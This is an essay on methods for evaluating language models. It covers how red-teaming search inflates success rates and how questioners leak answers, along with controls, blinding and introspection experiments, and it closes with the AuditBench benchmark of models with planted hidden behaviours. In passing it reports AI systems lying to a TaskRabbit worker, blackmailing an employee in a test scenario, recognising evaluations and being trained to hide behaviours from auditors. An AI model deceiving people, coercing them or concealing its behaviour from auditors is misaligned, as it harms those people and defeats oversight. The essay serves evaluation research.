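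Rainbow Teaming, an automated red-teaming project that searches for varied prompts that make a target respond unsafely, had the same trouble with its judge. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on it, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the first version kept prompts according to how confidently a classifier labelled the target's replies unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that they confused the classifier as well as the target. The classifier began to label safe replies unsafe, and the collection filled up with prompts that did not work. The team switched to a judge that compared replies with one another, which was harder to fool.

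Even so, a judge and human experts can disagree about the prompts that such a search finds. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) reports an automated success rate of 100% against all four target models in its cybersecurity tests, while human experts put the rates between 80% and 94%.

Having a different model score the stored answers is an easy way to check the original judge. *AgentRedBench* (2026) used Anthropic's Haiku as both attacker and judge, then had GPT-5.4 rescore 178 of the attempts. GPT-5.4 agreed with 89 of Haiku's 92 findings of full or partial harm and found harm in 11 attempts that Haiku had counted as failures, so Haiku had not inflated its own success rate here. The check can miss errors that both models make, so people should still read some of the transcripts.

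### The defence of adaptive search

Red-teamers can object that their work is supposed to be adaptive. Real attackers learn from failed attempts, so a fixed list of prompts would underestimate them. A single real failure also matters however the tester found it. If a model reveals someone's medical records on the 312th attempt, its earlier refusals don't protect that person.

A failed adaptive search can also provide better evidence than a fixed set of prompts. Kaur considers a campaign that succeeds against 90% of models with an unacceptable risk and 10% of models with an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the model's risk is unacceptable fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts that elicited harm from the two groups at rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need roughly 4,400 harmless answers to provide as much evidence. But if the campaign succeeds against 85% of the models with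 an acceptable risk, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

These are good reasons to search adaptively when the claim is that a failure exists. That claim holds after any number of retries, provided that the failure is real and the prompt did not supply it. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) make only this kind of claim in *Unknown Unknowns*. They wrote prompts likely to bring out ten types of manipulative behaviour, selected five per type, and tested three models on each. Three people labelled the answers. Every model showed the behaviour at least once, and Srivastav and colleagues say explicitly that they were not estimating how often it occurs.

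The success rate needs to be measured again after the search has ended, with every new attempt counted, including those that fail. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) repeat each attack many times against a target with varying random seeds, which gives a separate success rate for each prompt.

An evaluator might instead want to know how often an attacker with 50 tries would succeed. Measuring this means repeating the whole search from the beginning. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes which prompt looked best on the questions used in a search from how well the search procedure's prompts would perform, on average, on new questions. For red-teaming, Kaur recommends repeating a campaign with another operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.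 The share of such campaigns with at least one success is a good statistic if the report gives the number of tries allowed in each.

Neither measurement shows what caused the behaviour. The questioner's third prompt to the summarising model might produce the answer about milder words in 90% of new conversations only because the prompt asks about tone and attacks on companies. To attribute that answer to a hidden habit, the questioner would still need to compare the model with one that lacks the habit.

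### What to disclose

Readers can correct for a search only if they know how it was done. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Readers usually can't fill these gaps later unless the evaluators kept detailed logs. Kaur looked at nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

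A report should give the number of attempts, counting every conversation and every regenerated answer, and say whether the success rate is per answer, per prompt or per campaign. It should also state the stopping rule and whether the evaluator set it in advance, because fifty attempts planned from the start support a different estimate of the rate than fifty attempts that ended with the first success.

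The report should also list the prompts that the questioner discarded, or at least say how many were discarded and why. The count should include prompts abandoned after one disappointing answer, which are easy to forget. If the questioner or an AI investigator had to identify a hidden behaviour, the report should say how many guesses they were allowed (AuditBench, for example, allows ten per investigation) and whether they received any feedback between guesses. For automated searches, it should name the judge and say whether the judge's scores also guided the search.

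An honest account of the three conversations with the summarising model could be short: "We suspected that the model softens criticism of companies. We tried three prompts, each in a new conversation, and rewrote the prompt after reading each answer. We set no limit on attempts and stopped when an answer matched our suspicion. The first two prompts produced answers about quotations and neutral tone. We have not repeated the third prompt or tried it on another model."

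## How to test a result for leakage

In the three conversations with the summarising model described earlier, nobody repeated the last prompt or tried it on another model. Those checks are two of the six tests below for whether an answer came from the evaluator, listed roughly in order of effort. Most of the tests compare how often something happens under two conditions. A single changed answer may be chance, so an evaluator needs many runs of each condition.

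### Asking again in a fresh context

The simplest test is to ask the same question in new conversations. The leakage effect, *L*, is the difference that the session's history makes to the probability of an answer:

$$L = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{session history}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{fresh context}).$$

The evaluator estimates the first probability by restoring the session up to its last question and having the target answer that question repeatedly. Suppose 85 of 100 replays produce the answer that the summarising model softens criticism, compared with 40 of 100 fresh contexts. *L* is then 45 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. The earlier rounds made the answer more likely if *L* is clearly above zero, and less likely if it is clearly below.

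The test measures only the effect of the conversation history. The last question, "So do you soften criticism of companies?", names the habit, so that suggestion could explain all 40 "yes" answers in the fresh contexts. Asking an open question in a third set of conversations would show how many "yes" answers remain without the suggestion. If the questioner has already refined the prompt over several conversations, *L* can be close to zero even though the prompt itself suggests the answer. An average over many questions can also hide shifts in opposite directions, as it could have in the AMEL experiment on automated judges.

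A conversation's format can also change a model's answer. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven open-weight models update their estimates as evidence arrives. In one task, the models saw the results of coin flips and had to predict the next one. Qwen 2.5 3B's estimates were off by an average of 26.4 percentage points when each message contained one flip, 15.3 when each contained ten, and 18.2 when a single message contained all 100. The gap between formats was smaller in larger models.

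An evaluator can allow for this by adding a history of similar length that contains only neutral replies. Samanta and colleagues made a similar comparison with medical cases. A model received a patient's symptoms either one at a time, with acknowledgements such as "Noted" in between, or through a conversation with a simulated patient who described them accurately. In five of the seven models, the conversation lowered the final probability of the correct urgency level by 5 to 17 points.

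### Changing the verdicts

An evaluator can test whether the verdicts determined the answer by replaying the session with different verdicts. In a reversed version of the invented session, the questioner replies "Yes, that's it" when the target suggests the dates. Every version should end with the same open question, such as "So what is your habit?", because a final question that names one candidate would favour that candidate.

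Random verdicts give a baseline. Before each replay, the evaluator draws one of the three candidates at random and treats it as correct. A target unaffected by the verdicts will choose the drawn candidate as its final answer a third of the time, whichever candidates it tends to choose. If a target does so in 90% of replays, the verdicts almost completely determine its answer.

The evaluator can let the target generate new answers in every round to measure the effect of the whole exchange, or keep the original answers and change only the verdicts to isolate the effect of their wording. Some of the original answers may not make sense with the new verdicts, for example if the target keeps guessing after the questioner has told it that it was right.

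If a target's confession follows random verdicts, the confession is poor evidence, but the target may still have the habit, since a target that has it can also give in to a false rejection. A target that keeps returning to softened criticism after the questioner has rejected it is more informative, because the verdicts can't be the reason. The list of candidates still could be, since it is the same in every version.

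### Offering decoys

To use decoys, the evaluator runs the same script in separate conversations, sometimes with the true candidate and sometimes with an equally plausible false one. For the summarising model, a decoy might be a habit of rounding figures down. If the target agrees with decoys about as often as with the true candidate, its agreement provides little evidence about the true candidate.

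Suppose the target says "yes" to the true candidate 80% of the time and to decoys 60% of the time. A standard measure from signal detection theory, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), shows how well it tells them apart. The theory assumes that each candidate produces a signal of varying strength, and that the answer is "yes" whenever the signal exceeds some threshold. For both kinds of candidate, the strengths follow a bell curve with the same spread. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

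$$d' = z(\text{"yes" rate for the true candidate}) - z(\text{"yes" rate for decoys}),$$

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher rates and negative for lower ones. Here *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(60%) is 0.25, so d′ is 0.59. If the target had to choose between the true candidate and one decoy, the same model of the signals predicts that it would be right only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is far weaker than the 80% suggests.

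| "Yes" to the true candidate | "Yes" to decoys | d′ | A "yes" multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.58 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 4 |
| 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 16 |

The top two rows have nearly the same d′ because both targets distinguish the candidates equally well, even though one agrees more readily. A leading question that only makes the target more agreeable raises both "yes" rates and leaves d′ unchanged.

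Small samples make d′ very uncertain. With 50 independent answers for each kind of candidate, the 95% interval around a d′ of 0.59 runs from about 0.06 to 1.12. The formula also fails if a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to both the "yes" count and the "no" count for each kind of candidate.

If the questioner puts the true candidate and the decoys in one list, their order can affect the answer. With four options, BayesBench asks the question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once in each position, and averages the probabilities. This removes a preference for a position as long as the preference adds the same amount whichever option is there.

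Decoys need to be plausible. A target might reject "I write every third summary in French" because it is absurd, which would inflate d′. The true candidate might also describe language models in general better than the decoys do. If many assistants use mild words, a target could pick that answer over the decoys without having any special habit. Only comparing the target with other models can reveal this.

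### Running the script on a model without the behaviour

The next test is to run the whole script, including its hints and verdicts, on a model that lacks the behaviour. Any confession from this control model is false. If the control confesses about as often as the target, the script is probably producing the confessions. The test also measures how often a model without the behaviour says "yes", which is the rate that was missing from the likelihood ratio for the invented session.

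The false-confession rate can differ greatly between behaviours. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) used a no-behaviour control and found a rate of at most 1.5% for 12 of 14 behaviours but 16.5% for the other two. An evaluator should measure the rate separately for each behaviour, because an average would hide the behaviours that models readily claim to have.

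A low rate of missed confessions can't replace this control, because a model that confessed after every answer would have a rate of 0%. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report, after each answer, whether it had followed its instructions. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI separately identifies false confessions, in which the model followed its instructions but reported that it hadn't. Leading questions are likely to increase this second kind of error.

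The control should resemble the target as closely as possible. The best choice is usually the model as it was before developers trained the behaviour in, but outside evaluators often can't get it, and there may be no such model if the suspected habit arose without deliberate training. A control from another family may be less suggestible than the target, so its denials would not show that the target's confession is genuine. It may also have the same habit without anyone knowing.

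### Scoring again with neutral questions

Leakage can also happen when the judge reads the transcript. A judge that sees a confident, detailed question followed by a short "yes" may credit the target with the details. To test for this, the evaluator keeps the target's replies unchanged, rewrites the questioner's messages in neutral terms, and has the judge score the transcript again.

The idea comes from *The judge gets flattered first*, a blog post by johnsonjamesk about a training simulation for customer service staff. Two trainees got almost the same score from an AI grader, although only one had worked out how to solve the problem. The other had only agreed when the AI client named the problem and asked for a credit and a written plan. In the post's version of the test, the evaluator removes the client's coaching and grades again, and any change in the score means that the grader was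 scoring the client.

That rule should specify whether the score rises or falls. The post argues that an answer to a difficult open question deserves more credit than the same answer after a hint. A careful judge might give a higher score once the hints are gone, because the trainee appears to have found the solution alone. A lower score is the clearer sign of leakage, since the judge must have been giving credit for something in the messages that changed. If the judge only has to decide whether a statement appears in the target's replies, the score should not change.

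Using a test set built for this problem, johnsonjamesk found that a cheap grader could separate the two kinds of trainee once the grader's instructions clearly specified whose words to score. The post gives no figures. It also warns that the test detects only the kinds of help the evaluator thought to remove.

Rescoring cannot detect leakage into the target, because the target's replies stay fixed and still contain whatever they took from the original questions. Some replies also stop making sense when the questions change. For example, a bare "yes" answers "Do you soften criticism?" but not "How do you write summaries?", and a judge might lower the score for that reason. Hiding all of the questioner's messages from the judge has the same drawback.

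### Asking on a copy of the conversation

The last test shows when an answer changed. After each round, the evaluator copies the conversation, asks a test question in the copy, records the answer and discards the copy. This keeps the question out of the original session, where it could influence later answers, as a single forced "yes" or "no" did in the coupling experiment.

In the invented session, the evaluator could ask after every message which of the three habits the target has, if any. Suppose the probability of "softens criticism" is 30% after the questioner lists the candidates, 45% after one rejection and 90% after two. The second rejection then accounts for most of the increase, which the evaluator could not see by comparing only the beginning and end of the session.

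BayesBench uses copies to track models' judgements of social conflicts, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Another copy of the model played the original poster and revealed the facts over several messages. After each fact, the software added a multiple-choice question about who was at fault, read the probabilities of the two options and deleted the question. It did this twice, swapping the labels A and B the second time, and averaged the results.

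On the 14 posts where the forum had blamed the poster, Qwen 2.5 14B at first gave a 63% probability that the poster was at fault. By the end of a conversation with a neutral simulated poster, it gave 16%. Most of the evidence against the poster came late, so the facts should have pushed the probability up. Across the models, judgements were more favourable to the poster in conversation than when the models received the same facts with neutral acknowledgements. An evaluator who asked only at the end would not have known that Qwen had changed its judgement.

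Deleting the test question keeps it from affecting later rounds, but it can still influence the answer given on the copy of the conversation. Samanta and colleagues note that probabilities from a multiple-choice question can vary with the format and may not match what a model would write freely. The method also requires software that can copy a conversation, and asking a test question every round adds many model calls to a long session.

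### Inserted concepts as a full case

Experiments on introspection (a model's ability to report on its own internal state) show how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of controls. Researchers add a pattern that represents a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. Because they know which concept they added, they can check the answer.

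Lindsey (2026) introduced the experiment at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He obtained the pattern for a word by recording a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracting the average activations for other words. He added this pattern to the model's activations while it answered a different prompt, which explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting.

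The prompt suggests that something may have happened, and the insertion itself might make "yes" more likely whatever the question. Lindsey therefore included several controls:

- Without an insertion, the production models reported a thought in none of 100 trials.
- With an insertion, Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered "no".
- Random patterns had to be stronger than concept patterns to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials.
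- A reworded prompt invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it had no need to claim a detection just to mention the inserted one. The success rate was still 18% in 50 trials.

Zero false positives in 100 controls is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Even at that rate, a success multiplies the odds that an insertion took place by almost 7, compared with 1.3 in the example with an 80% "yes" rate. Other models did worse on the controls. Models without any training as assistants, and some versions trained to avoid refusals, often reported thoughts that nobody had inserted.

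The explanation in the prompt was important. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", inserting the concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept.

#### When the control answers shift as well

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tried a yes/no version on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Its accuracy appeared to reach 97.3%. The scoring adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", so a rise in the probability of "yes" could count as a detection even if "no" was still the more likely answer.

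Hahami and colleagues then asked control questions, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", after the same insertions. At the strongest setting, the log-odds of "yes" rose by 3.19 for the question about detection and by 3.22 for the control questions. Across 40 settings, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999. They concluded that the insertion simply made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question.

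*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation in the same model, using the control question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", but draws the opposite conclusion, that the result confirms "yes" reflects real sensitivity to the insertion. Hahami and colleagues' reading is more convincing, because if the model were detecting the insertion, its answer about arithmetic should not change in step with its answer about detection. Writing down beforehand which result would count as leakage would have settled how to interpret the correlation.

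A general bias towards "yes" doesn't help a model choose between options. Hahami and colleagues also inserted a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When two sentences contained insertions of different strengths, it identified the stronger one up to 83% of the time. Both results held only for insertions in the model's early layers.

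#### Noticing something but naming the wrong concept

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported a thought in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither did so in control trials without an insertion (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But the models rarely named the right concept, with best rates of 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama, even though the automatic grader accepted loosely related words.

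The models' wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers inserted. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. When the researchers stopped the insertion just before Qwen's reply, Qwen reported a thought about as often as before but mentioned the correct concept much less often. This suggests that the correct guesses often came from the insertion's continuing effect on word choice.

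Lederman and Mahowald also put the inserted word in the model's previous reply, so that it appeared to have said "Bread" instead of "Ok". At one layer, this raised how often Qwen named the word correctly from 6.1% to 23.8%. The effect on detection was smaller, at most 11.4 points at any layer. A correct answer may therefore come from a word in the conversation history rather than from knowledge of the model's internal state.

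Qwen mostly showed no bias towards "yes" on plain factual questions, but it had more trouble with questions that resembled the original prompt. After an insertion, it sometimes said it could feel hands, or that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The table compares these answers with Qwen's average detection rate of 53.9% at the same layer. The d′ values are rough because the two control rates measured with an insertion come from the strongest setting, while the detection rate is an average over five settings.

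| Control | "Yes" rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| The original question, with no insertion | 0% | 2.2 |
| The question about the cow, with an insertion | 16.3% | 1.1 |
| The question about hands, with an insertion | 29% | 0.65 |

The same detection rate looks excellent or modest depending on the control. The control without an insertion shows that the prompt alone does not produce "yes" answers. The other two controls show that an insertion can make Qwen agree to false claims when the prompt resembles the original.

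In a further control, Qwen read about another model and had to say whether someone had injected a thought into that model. It had no evidence either way, but at many layers it said "yes" as often as it did about itself. At some early layers it said "yes" much more often about itself, which Lederman and Mahowald first took as evidence of direct access to its own state. They withdrew this interpretation after a longer prompt about Qwen itself produced similarly low rates. The prompt about the other model had been longer than the original prompt about Qwen, so length could explain the gap.

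#### Choosing harder control questions

Easy questions can miss a bias, because even a real shift barely changes the probability of an answer the model is almost sure of. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) therefore tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on questions of varying difficulty. They inserted a concept into an earlier part of the conversation and stopped the insertion before asking about it.

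Answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, by up to 8.0 points on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Answers to the question about an inserted concept shifted by up to 39.1 points, but under several prompts they shifted less than answers to the questions people often get wrong.

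The same experiment shows that a suggestive prompt does not always produce false positives. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an insertion and 0.3% with one. After the model read a text arguing that AI introspection is possible, the probabilities were 0.8% and 39.9%. A text that only encouraged the model to agree would have raised both figures substantially. In Llama 3.3 70B, however, the same text reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

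#### What the two sides conclude

Lindsey concludes that some models have a limited awareness of their internal states, though it is unreliable and may rest on a shallow mechanism. Lederman and Mahowald also think detection is real at some layers, because the original question produced more "yes" answers at those layers than any of their control questions did. They think the models notice that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

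Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, support the case for detection in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) by tracing how it happens. They found that an inserted concept activates features in early layers, which then suppress later features that normally promote the answer "no". They say this is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards "yes", but add that the experiment is highly artificial and the mechanism may not apply to other kinds of introspection.

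Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models can detect insertions but doubt that this amounts to introspection. In the original design, every insertion also put the model in an unusual state, so its answers could not show which of the two it had detected. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these as insertions, even when told to distinguish insertions from the effects of the prompt.

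Singh and colleagues conclude that the models were responding to anything unusual, not specifically to a change in their internal state. This is close to Lederman and Mahowald's account, and much of the remaining disagreement is about whether noticing an anomaly should count as introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not include trials with a misleading prompt, so their results don't show whether their model could tell such a prompt from an insertion.

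## Blinding the questioner, the model and the judge

The tests described so far detect leakage after it has happened. Blinding is meant to prevent it by withholding information that could bias the participants. The questioner, the target and the judge each need different information withheld, and some are easier to blind than others.

### Clever Hans

The best-known demonstration of why blinding works involves Hans, a horse that the German mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to read, count and do arithmetic, and he answered by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (first published in German in 1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared questioners who knew the answer with questioners who did not. He alternated the two kinds of test so that tiredness or unfamiliar conditions could not explain a difference.

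| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody present knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number on a card | 41 of 42 (98%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |
| Find a named word in a row of signs | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

To test Hans's addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. In a spelling test, Pfungst knew the positions of only two letters, "a" and "s", in the table Hans used. Hans got those two right and all the others wrong.

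Hans relied on seeing the questioner. When he wore large blinders, he answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he could not. Pfungst found that questioners unintentionally jerked their heads slightly upwards when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans then stopped. Spectators who did not know about the movement never noticed it, however closely they watched.

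An earlier set of blinders was too small, so in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. He answered 72% of those correctly, but only 24% of the 25 tests in which he certainly had not seen the questioner. Von Osten counted both groups as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner, which gives a success rate of about 53% and suggests that Hans did not need to see anyone. Partial blinding can therefore be worse than none, because it makes a leaked answer look like a controlled result.

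### Nim

Seventy years later, psychologists at Columbia University raised a chimpanzee called Nim among teachers who used American Sign Language. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, analysed more than 19,000 of his sign combinations and found that the order of the signs was not random. For example, Nim usually put "more" before the thing he wanted, which looked like a rule of grammar.

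To keep track of their own influence, the teachers whispered into a cassette recorder during each session what Nim signed and whether he had done so spontaneously. But when Terrace and colleagues transcribed three and a half hours of videotape, they found that 87% of Nim's utterances directly followed a teacher's. Of these, 39% merely repeated some or all of the teacher's signs, which amounts to about 34% of all his utterances on the tapes, compared with 18% for children at a similar stage. Children also built on an adult's words more often, in 21% of their utterances, compared with 7% for Nim.

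Neither Nim's teachers nor the visiting experts fluent in sign language had noticed how much he depended on the teachers. Terrace later told Columbia Magazine that his team had been too busy watching the chimpanzee to pay attention to the teacher.

Films of other apes showed the same pattern. In one film about the chimpanzee Washoe, all 35 of her combinations came after a similar utterance or a prompt from her teacher. One of them, "baby in my drink", had been cited as creative, but the teacher had just pointed to a doll and then to the cup that held it, in the order of the English phrase. Terrace and colleagues admit that a few films are limited evidence, though they reasonably assume that the film-makers chose good examples.

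Because this was a review of recordings, not a blind experiment, it cannot show what Nim would have signed with a teacher who didn't know the expected answer. It does show that a questioner's own notes are a poor record of prompting. Chat software records every message automatically, but a report that quotes only the model's replies leaves out the questioner's messages, the part of the record that exposed the problem with Nim.

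### The same criticism of research on AI scheming

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that studies of AI scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the model's developers or users) repeat several errors of the ape research. They object that the studies use anecdotes, lack control conditions, rest on vague theories and attribute intentions to models without enough evidence. They also point out that most of the papers come from a small, close-knit community already worried about scheming, so the researchers may be inclined to find evidence of it.

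One of their examples comes from GPT-4's system card. OpenAI reported that the model tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not browse the web. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

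In another case, a model playing a company's assistant blackmailed an employee. The experimenters acknowledged in their supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the assistant's goal. Blinding the questioner would not have solved this problem, because the cue was in the scenario. The person writing the prompts therefore needs blinding as much as the person sending them.

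Summerfield and colleagues also answer objections they expect from other researchers. One is that anecdotes are a reasonable way to look for worst cases. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only repetition can settle which. Another is that the danger justifies a low standard of evidence. They reply that the importance of a conclusion should not affect how researchers assess the evidence for it. They concede that AI changes much faster than chimpanzees do, and that waiting for every possible control could make a study useless by the time it appears.

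Controls matter less when red-teamers only want to show that a failure exists, because one real failure is enough. They are still needed when a paper also makes claims about what a model wants.

Hans responded to tiny movements that left no trace, whereas nearly everything a language model receives is text that others can read later. Publishing the full transcript therefore provides some of the protection of blinding, but readers may still overlook a cue, as Nim's observers did even with the teacher in full view.

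### The questioner

The questioner must not know which answer would count as a success. When comparing a suspect model with a control, the questioner also should not know which is which. The simplest arrangement is for someone outside the conversation to hold this information. If no one person can be trusted with it, two people can each hold half, as von Osten and Pfungst did with Clever Hans's sums. An AI questioner also needs a fresh context and a workspace without old results.

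Even when the questioner doesn't know the answer, a bystander can leak it. Hans named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that his questioner had not worked out, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew all four answers. When Pfungst chose more distant dates, both the keeper and the horse failed. In a test of a language model, a revealing file name, a system message or a tool's output might leak the answer in the same way. A brief description can unblind an AI questioner, as when the abstract of a benchmark paper raised Petri's scores for reward hacking.

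A questioner who doesn't know the right answer can still cue a wrong one. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions that he only spoke inwardly. When von Osten blocked the supposed sound, for instance by closing his nose and mouth, Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong, but when he let the sound through, Hans got all 28 right. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers under both conditions, and even when he didn't think of the question. He concluded that von Osten had been influenced by his own expectations.

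If a language model gives the true answer to a questioner who doesn't know it, the questioner's knowledge cannot be the reason. But a blind questioner with a mistaken hunch could collect support that looks as neat as the support for a correct one. When nobody knows the truth, blinding alone can't distinguish a discovery from a hunch that the model's answers merely echo. That requires a control model without the behaviour.

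### The judge

A judge should not know which model, condition or round an answer comes from, or which result the evaluator hopes for. The evaluator therefore collects all the answers, removes names and labels, shuffles the answers and has the judge score each one in a fresh context. Pfungst took a similar precaution when he used stopwatches to check that the questioner's head moved before the horse stopped tapping. One observer timed the head and another the hoof. The questioner did not tell them his number, so neither could anticipate the last tap.

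The judge often needs to know the correct answer, as an examiner needs a marking key. This is harmless as long as the judge applies the same key to every condition. Without a clear key, judges can read too much into an answer. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", observers took it as a new name for the swan. Terrace and colleagues point out that she may just have named the water and then the bird, since her teachers often asked her what things were.

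A model's style remains in a transcript after its labels are removed. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), six models read one another's conversations and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. All the conversations in this comparison came from real use, yet the identity of the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use. The judges did not noticeably favour their own model family, and the effect persisted when they replaced up to nine of the latest messages with their own text.

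A judge's score can depend on which model wrote an answer, even if the judge hasn't been told. This matters most when an evaluator compares two models, because their answers differ more in style than answers from one model under two conditions. The evaluator can check the blinding by asking the judge, after it has scored everything, to guess which condition each answer came from. If it guesses much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

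### The target

Blinding a target means hiding both that it is being tested and which answer the evaluator expects. The first is difficult to hide because training data contains a great deal about tests, and test questions tend to be unusually tidy.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured performance. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

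| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |

The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best, so later models may well be harder to blind. Realistic tasks do not fully solve the problem. On two benchmarks built from practical software and office work, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the motive was to measure performance, but when Li and colleagues asked where the same transcripts came from, it identified them as tests more than 89% of the time.

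The models were asked directly whether they were being tested, so these figures measure how well they can recognize a test, not how often they do so on their own. The question could also make a model more likely to judge any conversation a test. This would not change AUROC if the question raised the scores of tests and real conversations equally, much as a general tendency to say "yes" does not change d′, but it could change AUROC if the question affected ambiguous cases more. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly.

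Models sometimes suggest, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it is unaware of one, since models without a reasoning stage mention tests less than 1% of the time. Awareness of a test can also affect results. In several experiments that Li and colleagues review, changing the activations associated with test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour.

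Hiding the expected answer is much easier. For example, an evaluator can compare how the summarising model treats articles that criticise companies and articles that criticise charities without ever mentioning criticism. The model might detect that it is being tested, but it would have no information about the comparison. If it detects a test equally often with both kinds of article, detection cannot easily explain a difference between its summaries. The difference might still be larger or smaller in real use.

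For the stopwatch measurements, Pfungst needed to observe von Osten and another regular questioner, Schillings, without making them self-conscious about their heads, so he told them that the watches were for measuring how fast the horse tapped.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, shows how these roles can fit together. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 known hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the model in two ways, then taught the resulting models not to confess in two ways, which gives four versions per behaviour.

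| Role | What it is given | What it is not given |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner (Claude Haiku 4.5) | The fact that the target has a planted behaviour | The behaviour |
| Target | A fictional name and developer | Any description of the behaviour in its system message |
| Judge (a language model) | The true behaviour and the questioner's predictions | Any need to work out the behaviour itself |

The questioner, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the investigator, talked to the target until the investigator had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments). It then made ten predictions, and the run succeeded if the judge found that at least one captured the true behaviour. The investigator made 16 attempts on each target with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. It received no verdicts on its predictions, so it could not use the judge to narrow them down.

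| Evidence available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation with the target | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of earlier Petri sessions | 30.9% |
| Conversation and replies from a copy pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and the target's continuations of many varied texts | 58.0% |

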